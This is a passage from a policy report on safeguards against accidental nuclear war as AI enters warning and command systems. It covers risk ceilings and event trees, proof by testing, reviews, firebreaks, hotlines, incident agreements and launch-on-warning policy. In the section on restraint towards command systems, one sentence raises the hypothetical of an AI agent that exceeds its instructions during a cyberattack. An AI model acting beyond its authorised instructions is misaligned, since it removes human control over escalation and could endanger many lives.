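Trump, Xi and President Putin also signed a declaration in Shenzhen that promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration sets no date for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Croucher (2026) does not list AI among the declaration's subjects in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. By late November 2026, the two governments had discussed military AI, but neither had published a commitment on its use in warning or missile defence.

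Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the United States and China to jointly define "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the phrase for very different levels of automation. His proposal appears in a set of papers by American and Chinese experts, which neither government has endorsed, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

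### A numerical ceiling

Saltini and Pan want governments to agree on a maximum chance of accidental nuclear launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year. Each state could meet the limit in its own way, with or without AI. They take the idea from civil nuclear power. American regulators once relied mainly on lists of required safety features, without asking how likely each accident was. In 1986 they set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

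To check a design against the ceiling, engineers would draw an event tree, which traces a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose that once a year an AI system reports a missile threat that does not exist. The backup systems miss the error one time in 1,000, officers then pass on the false report one time in 100, and a leader who receives it fires one time in 100. Multiplying these figures gives a 1 in 10 million chance of a mistaken launch each year. The ceiling covers all causes together, so this fault alone would use it up.

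The result depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. If the officers' screen relies on the same model as the backup, the officers might let through half of the errors that reach them. The risk would then be 1 in 200,000 a year, or 50 times the ceiling. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for false alarms in the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year, which is 90,000 times the ceiling.

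Proving that a system meets such a limit is much harder than calculating the limit. If a system has a yearly failure chance *p*, the chance that it runs for *n* years without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* years without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Yearly failure chance to rule out | Failure-free system-years needed | Time needed with nine identical systems |
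|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 33 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 333 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 333,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3.3 million years |

The nine nuclear-armed states have held nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, and none has launched one by accident. By the statistical rule of three, this record shows with 95% confidence only that the average risk is below about 0.6% per state per year. That limit still allows a 5% chance each year that one of the nine launches by accident. New software makes safety harder to prove, because the count of accident-free years starts over whenever an update changes how a system behaves.

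**Simulation** can produce far more system-years, because a computer can simulate a year in minutes. A million simulated years without a failure would show that the failure rate *in the simulation* is below 3 in a million a year. But suppose the simulation left out something that happens once a century, and the system fails in one such case out of ten. The real failure rate is then 1 in 1,000 a year, however well the simulation went. The Moon in 1960 and the sunlit clouds in 1983 were surprises of this kind.

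**Component testing** saves even more work when the parts fail independently. If each of two safeguards passes 3,000 tests, engineers can estimate that each one's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and that the chance of both failing is roughly 1 in a million or less. Testing the pair together to that standard would take 3 million trials. To check for independence, engineers can deliberately make the first safeguard fail and see whether the second fails too. If the second works in all 300 such trials, the chance of it failing when the first does is below 1%, but only for the kinds of fault the engineers thought of.

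The Federation of American Scientists also wants tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests could show how often officers accept false warnings in a drill. They cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack, and a drill that did would be dangerous.

Nuclear power also shows why calculated risks should be treated with caution. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with large releases of radioactive material at Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 10,000 reactor-years. That rate is a hundred times the American benchmark of one per million, although neither plant was American. Missile systems also face a problem that reactors don't, because an enemy may try to deceive them.

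Saltini and Pan accept that nobody may be able to calculate the risk with confidence, and that even the lowest achievable risk may be too high. They think trying to calculate it would still expose the weakness of unsupported promises. It would also help engineers compare designs, since an event tree shows where two safeguards depend on the same software. But a minister who is told the risk is "1 in 10 million" may stop worrying, and a rival could not check the figure without seeing the command system's weak points.

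### Reviews, sensors and separate networks

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent search for ways nuclear weapons could be detonated or used by accident or without authority. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that cover AI. It notes that developers of advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review could bring the two groups together and trace software that is not classed as nuclear but whose output reaches a president.

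Reviews are good at finding hidden connections and bad procedures, such as the 1980 checklists that had no entry for a faulty machine. But a review assesses a system at one moment, and a supplier may update the model a month later. Reviewers could require a new check after each major update, though that would also delay urgent security fixes. Reviewers also have to keep most of their findings secret, so a good result does little to reassure a rival.

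Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes independent audits and regular reports by military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations. He also wants governments to discuss automatic "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. One might stop an orbital defence from switching to automatic fire based on its own tracking data. Such rules are difficult to write because a firebreak that blocks only obvious nuclear steps will not stop a conventional strike on a shared radar, while a broader one may block a legitimate defence against a real attack.

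**Independent sensors** reduce false alarms, as long as officers can see at least one feed that has not passed through the fusion software. Requiring two sensors to agree means waiting for radar and missing more real attacks. If each sensor independently detects 99% of attacks, both will detect only about 98%. For a country whose submarines can retaliate later, having far fewer false alarms is worth that small loss in detection.

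**Separate nuclear and conventional networks** would make a conventional attack less likely to cut a nuclear link by mistake. If the satellites that carry a president's launch order did nothing else, an enemy could leave them alone, but it would also know exactly which satellites to destroy in a first strike. Some governments may prefer to keep the two networks mixed, hoping the risk of nuclear escalation will protect their conventional communications. Complete separation would be very expensive, but a state could still keep a few backup links for nuclear orders only.

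### Notices, hotlines and rules for incidents

Launch notices are meant to prevent errors like the one in 1995, when a real rocket looked like an attack. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests, and India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement in 2005. Software could compare every detected launch with a shared list of notices, which would be one of the safer uses of AI in warning. But a notice helps only if it reaches the crew, and a government planning a surprise attack could announce a test as cover. Officers should treat a notice as a reason to doubt that the launch is an attack, but keep watching the missile.

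Governments could also share warning data. Over the New Year of 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado in case the Y2K computer bug caused false alarms. Later that year the two countries agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

Hotlines help after something has gone wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notices day and night. According to War on the Rocks, the two countries extended the centers' role to cyber incidents in 2013. Such links cost little, but governments have to choose to use them. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it publicly. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in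 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

The US and China will need to agree on rules for when to use their new channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree which ones to pass on. If they report too many, an important message may get lost, but if they set the threshold too high, a warning may not arrive until after the other side has noticed the incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

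Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, has proposed an autonomous incidents agreement that would build on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. The two navies agreed to signal their manoeuvres and not to simulate attacks when their ships and aircraft met at close range, and to meet every year to discuss incidents. The new agreement could set minimum distances for uncrewed ships and aircraft, and rules for how states report malfunctions.

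This would help with a drone that strays towards a missile submarine. It would help less with software that behaves unexpectedly, because its owner cannot promise what it will do. A state could also claim that a deliberate attack was a malfunction. Regular meetings would make that excuse harder to repeat, because the other side would have a record of earlier claims.

None of these measures has strong enforcement. Russia stopped sharing information on its armed forces under one European agreement in 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. War on the Rocks adds that a sudden stop in notices can itself be a warning, since the rival may be preparing for something.

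### Giving up launch on warning

If a government will not fire until a nuclear weapon has exploded on its territory, a false alarm from a sensor cannot cause a launch. This policy protects against every recorded type of false alarm, including those that no engineer foresaw. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution calling for nuclear weapons to be taken off high alert.

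A public promise not to fire early would be easy to make but hard to trust, because the forces could still do it. Governments could make the promise more credible by making their land-based missiles physically slower to launch, for example by storing the warheads separately. But this creates another danger, because if both sides start putting the warheads back during a crisis, the first to finish gains an advantage.

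The United States could avoid much of this problem by relying on its submarines and keeping its silos slow to fire. If it gave up launch on warning, it might lose several hundred land-based missiles in a real attack, but it could still retaliate. Russia would give up more because it depends more on land-based missiles. A small state that could lose its whole arsenal by waiting has little reason to promise not to launch on warning unless its rivals first make its forces safer.

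### Dealing with an unstable rival

Most of these safeguards rely on a government that wants to avoid war and can control its forces. If a rival is unstable, the measures that would help depend on the kind of instability. A frightened ruler needs reason to believe he will survive if he avoids war, while a government losing control of its weapons needs help securing them.

**Assurances against decapitation** are meant to calm a frightened ruler. In the earlier example, a ruler who expected peace to end in his overthrow became willing to strike first at a 20% risk of attack instead of 60%. If an assurance halved the loss he expected from peace, his threshold would rise to about 47%. The United States gave an assurance of this kind in 2005, when it stated that it had no intention of attacking or invading North Korea. But it is hard to make a ruler believe one. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's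 nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. Few rulers will trust a verbal assurance after the strikes that killed Iran's leaders in 2026.

Actions may persuade the ruler more than words. A government could stop rehearsing raids on his bunkers, or keep the aircraft best suited to such raids away from his borders during a crisis. It could still threaten to retaliate if he used nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review states that there is no scenario in which Kim Jong Un's regime could use nuclear weapons and survive. That threat gives Kim a reason not to fire, while a plan to kill him before he fires gives him a reason to do so.

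**Restraint towards command systems** keeps a rival's ruler in contact with his forces, so that he can still order them to stop. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang would ban autonomous attacks on them. Both rules would address an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, but neither would stop a government from ordering an intrusion. A wider ban would be hard to verify, and would deprive intelligence agencies of information that might show a rival is *not* preparing to attack. In a conventional war, commanders would also resist sparing a headquarters just because it might have a nuclear role.

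**Help with weapon security** works best when the recipient fears thieves or rebels more than it fears the donor. From 1991 the United States paid to move, store and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons under the Nunn-Lugar programme. Moscow was short of money and wanted the weapons back under central control. Pakistan accepted some American help after 2001 but hid its weapons' locations. Donors can reduce such suspicion by sharing designs and training so that the recipient can build its own locks.

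A ruler who expects a strike to kill the leadership may refuse code locks on nuclear weapons, or give the codes to many officers. Security aid can also make a state more confident about moving weapons out of storage, which adds to the risks of transporting and dispersing them.

**Contacts below the leader** help when the leader is ill, missing or no longer in command. Officers who already know each other can ask whether a missile launch was a test. General Milley called his Chinese counterpart in 2020 and 2021 for a similar purpose. But a ruler who fears a coup may see a general's foreign contacts as evidence of a plot and punish officers who take the calls. The safest contacts are routine ones that the leader has approved, such as a daily test call. Even these can fail, as when North Korea stopped answering South Korea's daily calls in April 2023.

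Supporters of pre-emptive options reply that some rulers may attack even if they are reassured. Destroying even half of the missiles aimed at South Korea could save hundreds of thousands of lives. This argument is hard to dismiss, but fear of a pre-emptive strike could also make a ruler more likely to fire. Suppose there is a 5% chance that he will fire, and a loss of 100 if he does. Being able to destroy some of his missiles first might cut the loss to 60, but this ability is worth having only if his fear of it raises the chance to no more than about 8%. Nobody can measure such a change, so a government that keeps the option should at least avoid making it look like a plan to kill him.

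Another worry is that concessions reward nuclear threats. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Critics say North Korea took the aid and kept pursuing nuclear weapons. Defenders of the deal answer that the freeze kept the country from making plutonium for eight years.

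The objection that concessions reward a rival applies much more to money and recognition than to launch notices, hotlines or not interfering with command links. Those measures also protect the country that offers them, and the United States agreed to several of them with the Soviet Union without treating them as a reward.
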